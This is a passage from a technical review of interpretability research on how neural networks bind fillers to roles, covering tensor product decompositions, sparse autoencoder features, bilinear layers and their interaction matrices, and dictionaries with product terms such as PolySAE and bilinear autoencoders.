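Another approach is to propose the fillers and roles in advance and see whether they account for the activations. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced such a method, DISCOVER, in 2019. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, and to models that produce sentence embeddings. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* extends it to large language models. The method fits a tensor product representation, with learned filler vectors f and role vectors r, and passes it through a linear map W:

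h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ is the outer product and b is a constant vector. The researchers then replace the real activation h with this approximation and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

In one experiment, recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the approximation gave the correct reversed list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten trained networks. Giving every letter the same role worked very poorly, because that code is the same for every ordering of the letters. Defining roles by the neighbouring letters also did worse than using positions, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why positions worked better.

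The researchers trained a separate decoder for each of seven language models to reconstruct a whole sentence from the activation at its final period. On simple sentences such as "the captain helped the baker", the decoders made no mistakes at any layer tested, so they always recovered who helped whom. The period's activation can therefore contain all the information about who did what, even if that information has little effect on overall similarity, as Denning and colleagues found in other models.

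However, every simple sentence had the subject in second position, so the experiment could not distinguish roles from positions. With more varied sentences, including passives, roles based on linear position fitted much better than roles based on syntax. The period apparently records mainly word order. It therefore binds words to positions, and the network would still have to compute who did what from that binding.

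A good fit also does not show that the network uses the fitted roles. A detailed set of roles can reproduce a simpler one, so the fitted code may contain distinctions that the network lacks. As with Zhang and McCoy's fit, the method may have learned an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair.

DISCOVER tests whether a network stores each noun-position pair separately by withholding some pairs during fitting. Its test sentences join two past-tense clauses with "and", each with one noun as subject and another as object, and the fitting never sees ten of the nouns in each noun position. If the network stored each pair separately, the fitted code could at best place the nouns whose pairs it had seen and guess where the other n nouns go. The guess would be right 1/n! of the time, which is 50% for two new pairs and about 4% for four. Accuracy was well above this baseline at the middle layer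 of all seven models.

This success depended on a penalty that kept the fitted vectors small. In validation tests on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, accuracy on withheld pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. So methods that fit familiar sentences equally well can differ greatly in accuracy on new pairs. Tests on artificial networks with known codes support this use of withheld pairs. The method generalized to withheld pairs when the network combined fillers and roles systematically, and failed when it did not. But the sentences again had a fixed form, so the result shows only that nouns combine systematically with positions, which may or may not be roles.

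The interventions on GPT-OSS-20B come closer to a full role-swap test. The researchers approximated the activations at every layer and every token that varied between prompts. Roles based on the structure of each task worked best, and the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. The researchers then edited single elements, for example by subtracting "polite" as a modifier of the object and adding it as a modifier of the subject. Given "the economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should then respond as if the economists were polite. This worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. Across 31 types of edit, the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average.

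When the researchers changed which word was present, editing only that word's token worked almost as well as editing all the tokens. But when they changed a word's role, accuracy dropped substantially unless they also edited the later tokens. A role-swap test that edits only one token could therefore fail even if the decomposition is correct.

They also checked whether the edits changed sentence structure or just word order. Consider these two sentences:

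- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. In the first, it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits affected only linear position, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. For this type of sentence, when the task was to change the tense, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched edit never did. The difference was smaller for some sentences with relative clauses, where the mismatched edit worked 39% or 61% of the time. The edits therefore affect structure, but in some sentences they seem to affect linear position too.

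Most of the edits the paper describes in detail replace an element or move one. The edit closest to a role swap exchanges two numbers in an arithmetic expression, such as a + b × c, and it succeeded 97.8% of the time. Both numbers remain present, and the answer depends on which number is in which position. The corresponding test for language would swap the agent and patient of an event and check the answers across active, passive and cleft sentences.

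### Sparse autoencoder features

No one appears to have published a role-swap test of SAE features. The closest experiment is by Zhang and McCoy, who trained TopK SAEs on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and matched each feature to a concept such as "actor as subject". They scored a feature by the probability that it is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. The average score ranged from 72.5% to 97.9% across six models.

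These scores are weak evidence that a feature distinguishes roles. Suppose a feature responds equally to "actor" as subject and as object. Among the sentences in which the actor is not the subject, only one in 77 has the actor as object. The feature responds as strongly to those as to sentences with the actor as subject, but less strongly to the rest. It therefore scores about 99.4% as a detector of "actor as subject", even though it can't tell subject from object. That is higher than the average for any of the TopK SAEs.

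In the same experiment, SAEs trained with the correct labels scored up to 99.99%, which a dictionary of role-blind features could not reach. SAE features can therefore distinguish subject from object, at least for active sentences with a fixed word order. It remains an open question whether SAEs find such features without labels. Scoring each sentence only against its role-swapped version would help, because a feature that ignores roles would then score 50%.

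## Bilinear layers and their interaction matrices

In most MLPs, an analyst who knew every input and output feature still could not read from the weights how the inputs combine. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(d + b + m − 1), where d, b and m are the strengths of "dog", "bite" and "man" and each is either 0 or 1. When m = 0, the output is 1 only if d and b are both 1, so "dog" and "bite" interact. When m = 1, the output is d + b, so they do not interact. No fixed coefficient can describe the interaction between "dog" and "bite", because it depends on "man".

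Bilinear layers avoid this problem. Sharkey (2023) showed in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that each output of such a layer is a sum over pairs of input features, with a fixed coefficient for every pair. Networks may represent far more features than anyone could list, so Sharkey hoped that researchers could instead understand the smaller set of pairwise rules that construct them. The note contained no experiments, but Pearce and colleagues later tried the idea on image classifiers and small language models.

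### The bilinear tensor

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If W_k and V_k are row k of each matrix, neuron k computes

g_k(x) = (W_k·x)(V_k·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ W_kiV_kj xᵢxⱼ

The numbers B_kij = W_kiV_kj form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. The index k identifies the neuron, and i and j identify the pair of inputs that it multiplies.

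Another matrix then projects the neurons' values into the residual stream. Analysts usually study one direction u in the stream at a time, such as the direction that makes the word "good" more likely. If each unit of neuron k adds c_k along u, the layer's output along u is

y = Σ_k c_k g_k(x) = xᵀQx, with Q_ij = Σ_k c_kB_kij

Q is the interaction matrix for u. The interaction between two features with directions vᵢ and vⱼ has the coefficient vᵢᵀQvⱼ, which an analyst can calculate without running the model on any text.

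If the layer has biases, y also contains linear terms and a constant. Appending a constant 1 to x puts these terms in the same matrix. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because omitting them did not hurt performance.

### Why only the symmetric part matters

Any square matrix Q is the sum of two parts. The symmetric part, S = (Q + Qᵀ)/2, equals its own transpose. The antisymmetric part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, has −A as its transpose. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so

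xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

Only zero equals its own negative. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing, and y = xᵀSx.

For example, a neuron that multiplies d by b has W_k = (1, 0) and V_k = (0, 1). This gives

Q = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and S = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]]

A neuron that multiplied b by d would have the transpose of Q but the same S, so the order of the two factors does not affect what the layer computes.

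The argument for ignoring the antisymmetric part requires the same x on both sides of the matrix. An attention score combines vectors from two tokens, so the antisymmetric part of its matrix matters. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) studies both the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in trained heads.

From here on, Q stands for the symmetric part of the interaction matrix. The first derivative of y is 2Qx, which changes with the input, and the second derivative is 2Q, which is the same for every input. We can therefore determine from Q whether two features interact, which we cannot do from the Jacobian at a single input.

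### Three ways to analyze the tensor

Which method suits a layer depends on what the analyst already knows. Pearce and colleagues describe three.

If there are dictionaries for both the input and the output, the analyst can calculate a coefficient for each pair of input features and each output feature. For an SAE on the output, u is the encoder direction of the output feature, and the feature's strength is

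ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ vᵢᵀQvⱼ)

With 2,048 input features, as in one of their language models, each output feature has about 2.1 million coefficients, one for each pair of input features. But if only 30 input features are active on a given input, at most 465 of these coefficients affect the output. The formula leaves out whatever part of x the input dictionary fails to reconstruct.

If only the output direction is known, the analyst can decompose Q into its eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, and the output becomes

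y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This sum contains no products of different eigenvectors. Keeping the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the best k-term approximation to Q.

For example, the matrix S above represents the rabies rule d × b, which is an AND when d and b are 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of S are +0.5 and −0.5. The first eigenvector has equal weights on "dog" and "bite", and the second has opposite weights. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the two terms are (d + b)²/4 and −(d − b)²/4.

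| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bite only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, the positive and negative terms cancel. When both are present, the negative term is zero and the positive term is four times as large. Neither eigenvector alone is a feature, so an analyst has to consider them together to recognise the AND.

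An analyst who has no features can use a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) to find important output directions from the weights. The simplest version flattens the tensor into a matrix by merging the two input indices, then applies a singular value decomposition. Each component consists of an output direction and an interaction matrix, which the analyst can split into eigenvectors. In a digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions any easier to interpret than the digits themselves, but they expect the method to be more useful when there are many classes.

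### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

In their first experiments, Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. For each class, they decomposed the output's interaction matrix and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Most of the top eigenvectors for MNIST resembled a stroke of the digit or the whole digit. For the digit 5, two responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom part. The top eigenvectors for Fashion-MNIST were mostly edge detectors, for instance for the gap between trouser legs.

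Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a handful of eigenvectors per digit gave almost the full accuracy. Models that started from different random weights learned similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. However, without random noise in the training images, the eigenvectors put a lot of weight on outlying pixels.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to calculate patterns that, when added to an image, should make a classifier label it as a particular wrong digit. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled.

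A stricter test is whether the method can recover a known rule. Pearce and colleagues used a task from an interpretability challenge, in which a classifier must answer "true" if an image resembles either a certain picture of a 1 or its negative, with light and dark exchanged. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target picture. This eigenvector accounts for both halves of the rule because its dot product with the image is squared. The dot product is large and positive for the target and large and negative for the target's negative, so the square is large for both.

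Earlier solutions to the challenge needed the training data and a hint. This result is the paper's clearest evidence that eigenvectors can reveal what a network computes. But the rule is already close to a squared dot product, which suits the method unusually well. The method also does not work on the challenge's original network, so the result comes from a bilinear network instead.

### A negation circuit in a language model

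For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They then trained SAEs on the MLPs' inputs and outputs. In layer 4 they found an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. They call it the not-good feature. A second feature, not-bad, points in nearly the opposite direction and makes negative words more likely.

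The strongest interactions for not-good pair a feature for negation words with a feature that promotes negative words. Both kinds of feature interact very little with themselves, so the pattern is close to the AND above. If the story so far suggests "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead.

The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues far larger in magnitude than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. They are roughly equal and opposite, as they would be for an AND. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is active too, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue dominates.

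An approximation built from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's actual activation, or 0.76 when activations were large. These correlations correspond to about 44% and 58% of the variance, so the AND explains a substantial part of the feature's behaviour, but not all of it.

Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it does not show how common such clear cases are. They also don't report intervening on it, for example by removing the interaction and checking whether the model still handles negation. The coefficients come from the weights, but the features come from SAEs trained on text, so the table of interactions would not have contained this circuit if the SAEs had missed the negation feature.

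A broader test covered many features in the TinyStories model and in two models trained on web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million parameters. One eigenvector predicted an output feature's strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on the rest. The approximations are therefore better at predicting how strongly a feature responds than whether it responds at all.

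The result also depended heavily on the SAEs. In the largest model, training an SAE for 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two SAEs can thus reconstruct activations almost equally well, even though the layer's interactions look much simpler with one than with the other.

### What a bilinear layer can do with roles

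A layer can detect "not" and "bad" together just from the presence of both features, but it needs more information to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because plain features give the same input x for both sentences.

The layer can distinguish the roles if its input already marks them. In the four-dimensional example of additive binding, "dog bites man" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0), where the first and last entries stand for dog as biter and man as bitten. If Q has 0.5 in row 1, column 4 and in row 4, column 1, with zeros elsewhere, the output is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second.

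This works for any rule about pairs of fillers. Suppose that one block of x contains a vector p for the biter and another block contains a vector q for the one bitten. If C is the part of Q that links the first block to the second, the interaction between p and q contributes 2pᵀCq to the output. C need not be symmetric even though Q must be, so a bilinear layer can treat the biter and the one bitten differently, as long as an earlier part of the network has put them in separate blocks.

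In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task. The input had three blocks, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the correct output was x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃ for two fixed matrices A and B. Each active neuron in the bilinear network specialised in one of the two terms, whereas most neurons in a ReLU network responded to all three blocks. By deleting neurons from the bilinear network, they removed nearly all of the first term and kept over 90% of the accuracy on the second.

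In this experiment, the researchers put each filler in its own block, so the network did not have to find out which filler belonged where, which is the difficult part in language. Nema and colleagues also caution that less structured tasks may not produce such a clean separation.

In a transformer, attention can help mark which token a feature came from. A head's OV matrix transforms what the head copies, so "dog" copied from an earlier token reaches the MLP along a different direction from "dog" at the current token. Sharkey worked out the resulting formula for a one-layer transformer. It has separate terms for products of the current token with itself, of the current token with a copied token, and of two copied tokens.

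In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) read such interactions from a one-layer model of TinyStories. They looked for pairs of an earlier token and a current token that make a quotation mark more likely, where each order of the two tokens has its own weight. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

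Interactions of this kind can also avoid the error that Elhage and colleagues found in single attention heads. A bilinear MLP can link an earlier "keep" and a current "in" to "mind" without also linking "keep" and "at" to "mind". However, the OV matrix marks only that one token came earlier, and in a passive sentence the earlier token is the one bitten, not the biter. The network would need to mark roles in some other way, and neither of these language experiments tested whether it does.

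### Limits of the eigenvectors

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but the directions a network uses need not be. Suppose the output is (p·x)² + (q·x)², where p and q are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors then point along p + q and p − q, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector points along p or q.

Eigenvectors are also ambiguous when their eigenvalues are equal. If the output is ab + cd for four separate features, one eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 has equal weights on a and b, and another has equal weights on c and d. An eigenvector with equal weights on all four is just as valid, but it doesn't show that a is multiplied by b and c by d. The coefficients between known features do show this, so eigenvectors can't fully replace a dictionary of features.

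Eigenvectors can also mix unrelated meanings. In the one-layer model, the top positive eigenvector for the output "swim" responded to phrases such as "love to", which could precede many verbs, and to text about putting on clothes, which is relevant to "swimsuit". Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect such mixtures to be common in language models, because most features are inactive on any one input. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor, so that directions would no longer have to be perpendicular. Other researchers put products into the dictionary instead of the network, as in PolySAE and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026).

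### The cost of giving up SwiGLU

SwiGLU's nonlinear factor changes with the input, so no single matrix Q describes a SwiGLU layer exactly. Researchers therefore have to train a bilinear model from scratch or convert an existing model into a bilinear one.

Bilinear layers appear to perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers in the models tested so far. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, the bilinear version scored 73.81 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 74.56 for SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer models on TinyStories and found that SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical, at 1.336 and 1.337.

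Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters and found essentially no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs. Also replacing softmax attention with a polynomial version required about 4% more data. But at the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size.

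A SwiGLU layer can be converted to a bilinear one because its activation function φ(z) is z × sigmoid(βz), which becomes z/2 when β is 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced β from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its SwiGLU layers, and the gap was still shrinking. However, conversion changes the model's weights, so an analysis of the bilinear version may not apply to the original.

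These comparisons stop at about one billion parameters, so it is unknown how much performance leading models would lose by using bilinear layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) explores a compromise, a gated layer whose modified quadratic activation is meant to keep the eigenvalue structure of bilinear weights.

### Stacks of bilinear layers

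Each additional bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs that a network can multiply together, so three layers can produce products of eight inputs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a deep network one layer at a time, using each eigenvector as the output direction for the layer below. This gave readable results for a two-layer digit classifier, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers and would reach about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ per output in a six-layer network with 512 dimensions.

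In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this by analyzing the layers together. Their algorithm finds the directions between layers that matter most for the network's final output and discards the rest. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, they removed around 70% of the directions without reducing its accuracy of about 85%. At one point between layers, decomposing the layers separately gave an effective dimension of 166, while the joint analysis gave about 3.

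The joint analysis also showed that the last layer did most of the multiplying between patterns. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the interaction matrices' size. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly added patterns together, although they could have multiplied them. The networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

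The symmetry argument extends to deep networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two polynomial networks compute the same function exactly when the symmetric parts of their tensors are equal. They use this to measure the similarity of two networks from their weights alone. Exchanging W and V, for example, changes the weights but not the similarity.

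In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They scored how clearly each measure separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on ordinary images scored 0.09, the weight-based measure scored 0.24, and the same measure for the output "9" alone scored 0.43. The weight-based measure can therefore reveal an interaction that ordinary data never trigger.

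The measure is equivalent to comparing the networks on random inputs in which every direction is equally likely. An interaction between two features that never occur together therefore counts as much as one that the network uses constantly, which is a drawback for studying features. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at identifying the components responsible.

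A layer may have several exact decompositions, so researchers also need a way to choose between them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical criterion for choosing the shortest description from which one can still reconstruct what each component does, within a chosen margin of error. For the rabies rule, "dog times bite" and the difference of two squares are both exact, but the product is shorter if "dog" and "bite" are already features.

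## Sparse dictionaries with product terms

Reading interactions from the weights requires bilinear layers, which most current language models do not have. A dictionary with product terms needs only the model's activations, so it can be used with any architecture. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds products of features to the decoder of an SAE. Bilinear autoencoders instead build each feature from products of the raw activation. Both methods describe how an activation is composed, so a product term in the dictionary is not by itself evidence that the network computed a product.

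### A decoder that multiplies features

An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" with a dedicated feature, which has no visible connection to stars or coffee. It can also activate "star" and "coffee" together, but this gives the same sum as any other text that activates both. PolySAE keeps the two features and adds a direction for their product.

The encoder is the usual one, a linear projection followed by a rule that keeps only the largest strengths. The decoder is

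x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and c is a constant vector. Each feature has a direction aᵢ, each pair a direction bᵢⱼ and each triple a direction gᵢⱼₖ. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ scale the product terms, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

A feature's contribution now depends on which others are active. Suppose only "star" and "coffee" matter, and leave out the triples and the products of a feature with itself. If "coffee" is inactive, "star" adds z_star a_star to the reconstruction. If "coffee" is active, "star" adds

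z_star (a_star + 2λ₂ z_coffee b_star,coffee)

The factor of 2 appears because the sum contains the pair in both orders. An analyst therefore can't describe "star" by a single direction, as they could with an ordinary SAE.

A separate direction for every pair would be far too expensive. GPT-2 Small has a stream of 768 dimensions, so a dictionary with 16,384 features would need about 206 billion numbers for the pairs alone. PolySAE instead gives each feature a short vector uᵢ and adds these up, weighted by strength, to get p = Σᵢ zᵢuᵢ. It then squares the first 64 entries of p and multiplies each square by a learned output direction c_r. Expanding the squares gives

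Σ_r p_r² c_r = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ (Σ_r u_ir u_jr c_r)

so the expression in brackets is bᵢⱼ. Cubes of the same entries give the triples, and all 768 entries of p together give the linear term. For GPT-2 Small this adds about 690,000 parameters, less than 3% of the SAE, and training takes about 20% longer.

The 64 numbers for "star" and the 64 for "coffee" completely determine how the two interact, and PolySAE uses the same numbers for each feature's interactions with all other features. It can therefore assign a sensible direction to a pair that is too rare to learn separately. But it can also assign a strong interaction to a pair that never occurs in the training text, because both features interact strongly with others.

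### Probing and reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of four language models. They used three types of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones also reconstruct well. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with about 64 active per token.

They then tested the features on six classification tasks, such as identifying the profession in a biography or the programming language of some code. For each task, they picked the feature whose average strength differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on that feature alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. PolySAE's average score was about 8 points higher.

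They also report how much the scores rise when the classifier can use five features. The five-feature scores below are the one-feature scores plus these gains, averaged over the three SAE types.

| Model | SAE, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | SAE, five features | PolySAE, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
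| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With five features, the average advantage falls to about 5.5 points. In Gemma, the largest model, it almost disappears, and with the TopK rule the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead. Part of PolySAE's advantage therefore comes from concentrating information about a class in a single feature, where an ordinary SAE spreads it over several. This helps someone who reads features one at a time, but the Gemma results leave some doubt about whether the advantage would hold in larger models.

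These classifiers use only the strengths from the encoder. Their results show that training with product terms leads the encoder to learn different features, which work better on these tasks. The classifiers do not test whether any particular product means anything.

Reconstruction was about equally good with and without products. PolySAE's squared error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three. Replacing the real activations with either SAE's reconstructions also had nearly the same effect on the models' predictions. This is a little surprising, since PolySAE has more parameters and could match an ordinary SAE by setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer "star times coffee" to a dedicated "Starbucks" feature. Activations may still contain products, because an ordinary SAE can use such a feature to make up for a missing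 product.

### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues used the TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 Small to test whether the product terms only record which features tend to be active together, in which case a table of counts could replace them. They measured the strength of each interaction by the length of λ₂bᵢⱼ, which depends only on the decoder's weights, and counted how often each pair of features was active on the same token in a million web documents. The correlation between interaction strength and count was 0.06. The ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two features' strengths instead, and its correlation with the count was 0.82.

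The low figure rules out a simple count of how often two features are active together. The contrast with 0.82 is much less informative, because covariance is itself close to such a count. If every strength is either 0 or 1, the average of zᵢzⱼ is the fraction of tokens on which both features are active, and the covariance only subtracts the product of their separate frequencies. One would therefore expect a high correlation for almost any dictionary, probably including PolySAE's own features.

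A decoder with random weights would also have a correlation near zero, since its weights would be unrelated to the text. So we can't tell from a correlation of 0.06 whether the interactions capture meaning. Further comparisons with the covariance of PolySAE's features and the interaction strengths of an untrained decoder would help.

The decoder's weights also do not measure interaction inside the language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer by measuring how much different features contribute to the input of the same MLP neuron.

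### Are the interactions meaningful?

The examples in *PolySAE* are often easy to understand. At the word "Starbucks", the "star" and "coffee" features are both active and interact strongly, while the ordinary SAE has a feature for names such as Apple and Google. Other strong pairs combine "administration" with the ending "-ers" in "administrators", and "economy" with "magazine" in the name of *The Economist*. Triples add more context, such as one that combines "-ing", "stock market" and "invest" at the start of "Investing.com".

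To estimate how common such cases are, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 most active features, which form about 50 million pairs. Of these pairs, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of them from 0 to 1, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the pair terms add at least 8,550 compositional concepts to the dictionary.

The scores don't support that conclusion very well. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini received typical tokens for both features and passages in which both were active. It then scored how well each passage matched the "composite concept" that the two features imply. A passage about a dog bite would match the composite of "dog" and "bite" whether or not the decoder had a product term for them. The experiment lacks a control group of pairs that are active together just as often but interact weakly. If those scored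 above 0.9 less than 12% of the time, the difference would be evidence that the weights pick out meaningful combinations.

An intervention could provide stronger evidence, and the paper includes one on GPT-2 Small. The researchers chose 27 composite concepts and wrote 12 prompts for each. While the model generated text, they added a multiple of

a₁ + a₂

to the residual stream, where a₁ and a₂ are the directions of the two features that make up the concept. They measured where the target word ranked among the model's predictions for the next token. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They also did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

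For example, one prompt required the name of a controversial cross-border pipeline, and the target was "Keystone XL". The model produced that name after the researchers added PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil". With the ordinary SAE's directions, it produced Trans Mountain, a pipeline that also carries Canadian oil.

The vector that Koromilas and colleagues add is the sum of two first-order directions and omits the interaction term b₁₂, although they present this as steering with learned interactions. A follow-up test also omits b₁₂. It compared a₁ + a₂ with the average difference between activations for text with and without the concept, and the cosine similarity was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. Both results suggest that PolySAE learns better directions for individual features. If anything, they show that a plain sum can partly produce a composite concept, perhaps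 because later layers combine the two features. To test the product term, the researchers would have to add b₁₂ as well and check whether the target's rank improves further, or remove it from an activation where both features are present.

### "House dog" and "dog house"

A house dog is a dog that lives indoors, and a dog house is a kennel. In both phrases, the first noun modifies the second, which names the kind of thing being described. The nouns "house" and "dog" are the fillers, and "modifier" and "head" are the roles.

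Suppose that the features "dog" and "house" are both active with strength 1 at the end of both "dog house" and "house dog". The codes are then identical, and so are PolySAE's reconstructions. If PolySAE has learned to add a "kennel" direction whenever "dog" and "house" are both active, it will add that direction for "house dog" as well. Swapping i and j doesn't change the formula for bᵢⱼ, so the pair term is symmetric, like the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer.

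In practice the strengths would probably differ, because the activation at a token usually says more about that token than about the one before it. They might look like this:

| Phrase | "Dog" | "House" | Dog × house |
|---|---|---|---|
| House dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog house | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pair term is still the same for both phrases. The linear terms differ, and so do triples that contain a feature twice, since dog × dog × house is 0.5 for the house dog and 0.25 for the dog house. PolySAE can therefore reconstruct the two phrases differently. But the information about word order comes from the strengths of the individual features, which an ordinary SAE has too. Strength is also an unreliable marker of role, because "house" could be weak when the text is only vaguely about a house.

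If the encoder had learned separate features for "dog as modifier" and "dog as head", and likewise for "house", each phrase would activate a different pair. The decoder could then add "kennel" only for the dog house. The encoder's features would already contain the binding, and the product would supply only the meaning of the compound.

Koromilas and colleagues cite tensor product binding as a precedent and often describe their interactions as binding features together. However, tensor product binding multiplies a filler by a role, while PolySAE multiplies features from a single list, none of which has to be a role. None of their experiments compares phrases with the order reversed. The evidence so far suggests that PolySAE describes interactions within a reconstruction, but not that it recovers bindings beyond those its encoder finds.

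The dictionary in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the two factors distinct by building each feature from one item on a "base" list and one on an "extension" list. "Dog" from the base list with "house" from the extension list would be a different feature from "house" with "dog". In the paper's examples, however, the extension item seems to narrow what the base item responds to more than it gives that item a role. One base item responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual topics. Combining it with an extension item for regions left only the directions, and with one for comparisons, only "-like". A third combination responded to names of steroids and hormones, which would not be expected from either part.

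That design also tends to group features that are active together. In experiments, ordinary SAE features that were often active together usually corresponded to features built from the same pair of lists.

### Bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE multiplies features that the encoder has already found. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply projections of the raw activation instead, and the product is itself the feature. Its strength is

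fⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

where lⱼ and rⱼ are learned vectors. This is the formula for a bilinear neuron, but here it belongs to a dictionary that researchers train on the activations of an ordinary language model.

The reconstruction target is also different. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, as the sum

X̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

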